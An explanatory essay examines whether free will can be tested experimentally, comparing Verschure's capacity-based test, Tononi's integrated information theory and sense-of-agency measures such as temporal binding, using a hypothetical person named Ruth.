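Experiential ownership means that Ruth recognises the decision and the action as her own. In the model, her sense of ownership falls when she ends up further from her goal than she expected, or when her movements don't go as predicted. Small errors make no difference, but an error twice as large as she normally tolerates halves the part of her sense of ownership that depends on that kind of error. A tester could take over part of her movement and check whether her sense of ownership fell. If it stayed high while somebody else was controlling the movement, Verschure would call her a "puppet".

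### What passing the test would show

Ordinary experiments could refute some of this. Verschure predicts, for example, that the brain chemical acetylcholine sets how widely people explore their options throughout a decision, while bursts of noradrenaline restart the search. Blocking either chemical should remove that chemical's effect and leave the other's intact. If it didn't, that would cast doubt on his account of how the brain produces leeway.

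Other quantities will be hard to measure in a living person because they are defined within his model. Nobody can tell from Ruth's brain how many steps ahead she is thinking without first accepting his view of which signals correspond to steps. He reasonably allows a verdict of "not identified" when a quantity can't be measured, but this means a test on a person could end without an answer.

Verschure cites work with stroke patients in which enhancing the movements of a weakened arm, in line with their intentions, led them to use that arm more. The patients regarded the movements as fully their own. Verschure treats this as confirmation of his model, in which ownership should survive when an action achieves what the person intended. But the finding also raises a difficulty, because it means that people can feel full ownership of a movement they produced only in part. He therefore adds a separate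 measure of how much good a person's own action did compared with what would have happened without it.

Passing is hard because it requires all six capacities, and a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Suppose Ruth agonises over the wallet for most of a night, reaches no decision, and then returns it because she can't bear to think about it any longer. She might score badly on integrity, yet many people would say she returned the wallet freely.

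The list is also open to dispute. In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) proposed an earlier set of capacities that begins with access to unpredictability and the ability to tune it. Verschure rules out randomness as a source of freedom because he thinks choices that came from noise would be a matter of luck. Experiments could show whether Ruth's brain uses unpredictability when she generates options, but not whether unpredictability should be on the list, since that depends on what free will is.

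Verschure's treatment of Libet shows that whether the experiments threaten free will depends on how it is defined. He interprets the readiness potential as the brain loading a movement it has not yet released, and accepts that awareness of an urge does not start the movement. In his account, consciousness reviews actions afterwards and shapes later ones, so Libet's timings do not threaten responsible autonomy. However, someone who thinks that free will requires conscious control over the current movement could say that Verschure has conceded Libet's point.

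A libertarian would not accept a high score as evidence of free will. In Verschure's model, leeway is deterministic, so if everything were the same up to the moment of choosing, Ruth would think of the same options and do the same thing with the wallet. Verschure says his account leaves the standard objection that nobody controls the distant past "not defeated but reframed", because Ruth's own learning history makes the difference to her choice. But a libertarian will reply that if determinism is true, the distant past also fixed that history.

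The test would appeal much more to a compatibilist, because Ruth's needs, her understanding of other people and her ability to hold back are close to what compatibilists mean by responding to reasons. But Verschure concedes that an indoctrinated person could pass. If a sect had brought Ruth up to hand every lost wallet to its leader, she might infer the norm, weigh it against her needs, stick to her decision and regard it as her own. Compatibilists who think that indoctrination undermines freedom would need to know how she acquired her norms as well as how she uses them. And no score can establish that compatibilism is correct, as Northcott argues about compatibilist tests in general.

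Verschure also wants to use the test on artificial intelligence, in place of the Turing test, which measures only whether a machine can pass for a human. He judges that current AI systems fall short, partly because people supply their goals.

### Only what exists for itself can cause

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues start with the question of what it feels like to decide, which Verschure sets aside. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that if integrated information theory is right, people have free will "in a genuine sense", not merely in the practical sense of acting without duress. Integrated information theory is Tononi's theory of what consciousness is and which physical things have it.

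The theory begins with evidence from the inside. Tononi's group think anyone can tell by reflecting that every experience has certain properties. It exists for the person having it. It is a single whole, so Ruth can't see the left half of her kitchen in one experience and the right half in a separate one. It also has definite limits. They then look for something physical with matching properties. In their view, to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected, so whatever is conscious must affect itself as a single whole.

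Two light switches can illustrate what it means to act as a whole. Suppose they are wired so that every second each takes the position the other just had. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off next and B will be on. Cutting both wires and replacing each missing signal with a coin toss lowers the probability of that result from 1 to 1/4, so the pair does something together that its separate parts do not. If each switch instead kept its own position, cutting any wires between them would change nothing. The theory's actual measure, integrated information, is more complicated, but it also compares a whole with its separated parts.

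Many overlapping groups of neurons in Ruth's brain have some integrated information. The theory holds that only the group with the most exists for itself, and that this group underlies her consciousness. A single neuron within it does not exist for itself, though an observer can still pick it out and study it. Tononi and his colleagues add that only what truly exists can cause anything. It follows that Ruth, not her neurons, causes her decision to return the wallet.

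On Tononi's view, Ruth's neurons are not causes in their own right, and she alone causes her arm to move. This reverses the familiar sceptical worry that her neurons cause the whole movement and her conscious decision contributes nothing.

Researchers can, in principle, measure integrated information, which is supposed to give them outside evidence about this kind of freedom. They would put the neurons into every possible state and record what each state led to. For *n* units that can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ states, so a table giving the probability of each state following each state has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries. Ten units need about a million entries, and twenty need about a trillion. Nobody could fill in the table for a brain, so any test has to rely on more indirect predictions.

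Tononi and colleagues describe a free decision as a sequence of four experiences: imagining alternatives, seeing reasons for them, deciding, and controlling the action. They hold that people exercise more free will when they better understand the context of a decision. They therefore predict that choosing when to flex a finger involves very little free will, while deciding whether to leave a job involves a good deal.

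To test this, researchers could compare the two kinds of decision while keeping the final movement the same, as Maoz's team did with donations, and look for signs that the conscious part of the brain acted more as a single whole during the weighty decision. They would also have to disturb that part of the brain and see whether the choice changed, since a recording alone does not show what caused what. But finding the predicted difference would support the theory only slightly, because almost any account of the brain would predict more widespread and coordinated activity when someone decides about a career than when they flex a finger.

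The argument depends above all on the theory of consciousness being correct, as Tononi's group acknowledge. They think experiments can establish that, but experiments would support some parts of the theory better than others. Even if scientists found that consciousness always comes with high integrated information, someone could still hold that neurons exist and cause movements just as hearts exist and pump blood. Both sides would predict the same neural activity and movement of Ruth's arm, so no recording could settle whether Ruth or her neurons caused the movement.

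The step from an experience to its physical basis is also doubtful. Ruth's view of her kitchen may be a single whole, but the brain process behind it need not have the same kind of unity, just as a photograph of a circle can be stored as a string of digits that isn't round.

A libertarian would probably not accept the result either, even though Tononi's group mean to defend free will in the metaphysical sense. Their argument is about what causes a decision, but a libertarian also asks whether the past left the decision open. The two connected switches are completely deterministic, yet they act as a whole. By the same reasoning, Ruth could be the true cause of returning the wallet even if the state of the world in 1900 had already determined that she would.

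A compatibilist has the opposite complaint, that the theory requires more metaphysics than compatibilism needs and too little evidence about reasons. Showing that Ruth's conscious self caused an action would not show that she could control it, because the conscious part of her brain might also be the cause when she goes running under a compulsion to exercise.

The two definitions also conflict over machines. Verschure thinks the capacities in his definition could exist in any material, whereas Tononi's group hold that a computer simulating Ruth's brain would not genuinely exist or cause anything. If the computer passed Verschure's test, both sides could accept the measurements and still disagree about whether the computer was free.

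### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists have more experience measuring the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects. The simplest method is to ask people how much control they felt, but they may give the answer they think is reasonable. Researchers therefore also use temporal binding. When a person presses a key and hears a tone shortly afterwards, the interval seems shorter to them than an equal interval between two events they had no part in. Researchers assume that the more control the person feels, the shorter the interval should seem.

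*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, which found that coercion can reduce temporal binding even when people carry out the action normally. Temporal binding looks promising as a measure of freedom because coercion is the clearest case in which compatibilists say people lose it.

But Kong also reviews evidence that binding depends on other things, including whether people can predict the effect, whether they believe one event caused the other, and where they direct their attention. Orders could change some of these too. If Ruth is only doing as she is told, she may pay less attention to what happens next. Verschure has similar doubts, which is one reason he didn't base his own measure of ownership on binding. Studies have found that binding is often unrelated to people's ratings of control, so the two methods may not measure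 the same feeling.

Even a perfect measure of the feeling of agency would not measure freedom. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* distinguishes this feeling from the facts about who did what, because people sometimes feel they have done things they haven't, as some of Wegner and Wheatley's students seem to have, and sometimes don't feel responsible for things they did. Coercion can also make the feeling misleading, since a soldier who feels like a mere instrument may still be able to refuse an order. A skilled salesman can leave a customer feeling that the purchase was entirely her own idea.

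Kong herself proposes looking earlier in the process. She distinguishes agency over outcomes, such as lighting a lamp, from agency over bodily movements and agency over decisions. Agency over decisions is the experience of making and committing to a decision, which requires no movement. If Ruth resolves not to answer a rude message, she may feel strongly that she decided without having moved at all. Kong points out that some people with schizophrenia experience thoughts as coming from someone else, which suggests that the sense of agency over purely mental events can go wrong on its own.

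The feeling of making a silent decision is closer to what people mean by free will than hearing a tone after pressing a key. It is also harder to measure, because temporal binding needs an action and an effect, and a silent decision has neither. If researchers add a key press to mark the decision, they have to separate the feeling of deciding from the feeling of pressing. Asking people instead means relying on reports that nobody can check directly.

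Kong is particularly concerned that generative AI could influence people while they are still deciding. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot about two job offers, and it mentions only the advantages of one. She might take that job and feel that the decision was fully hers. A high rating for agency over decisions would then not reveal the influence. To detect it, researchers would have to give similar people balanced advice and see whether they chose differently.

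Other researchers study how people judge their control rather than how they feel it. The University of Oxford's *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control* (2026) describes work that used brain imaging and brain stimulation to identify mechanisms that help people work out whether their own actions or outside circumstances caused what happened to them. If Ruth misses a train, she may wonder whether she left home too late or the train left early. Getting this right is useful because she can change when she leaves home but not when the train leaves.

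Such a judgement can be correct without revealing anything about free will. Ruth may have missed the train because she left late, whether or not earlier events fixed when she left. Studying how the brain judges control explains how people reach their answers, but it doesn't test whether they have control, just as studying how the brain judges distance doesn't measure the distance. If stimulating Ruth's brain made her blame the railway, her judgement would change, but she would still have left home late.

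A libertarian has no reason to accept either kind of result as evidence of freedom, because people in a deterministic universe could also feel in control and correctly judge that they caused an outcome. A compatibilist can use the coercion finding as a clue, but she also needs to know whether people under orders can still respond to reasons. An experimenter could order Ruth to press a key repeatedly and, on a few trials, tell her that the next press will cancel a donation to her favourite charity. If she refused on those trials, she could still respond to reasons, even if her temporal binding had been weak. If she cared about the charity and pressed anyway, strong binding would not be evidence that she could have stopped.
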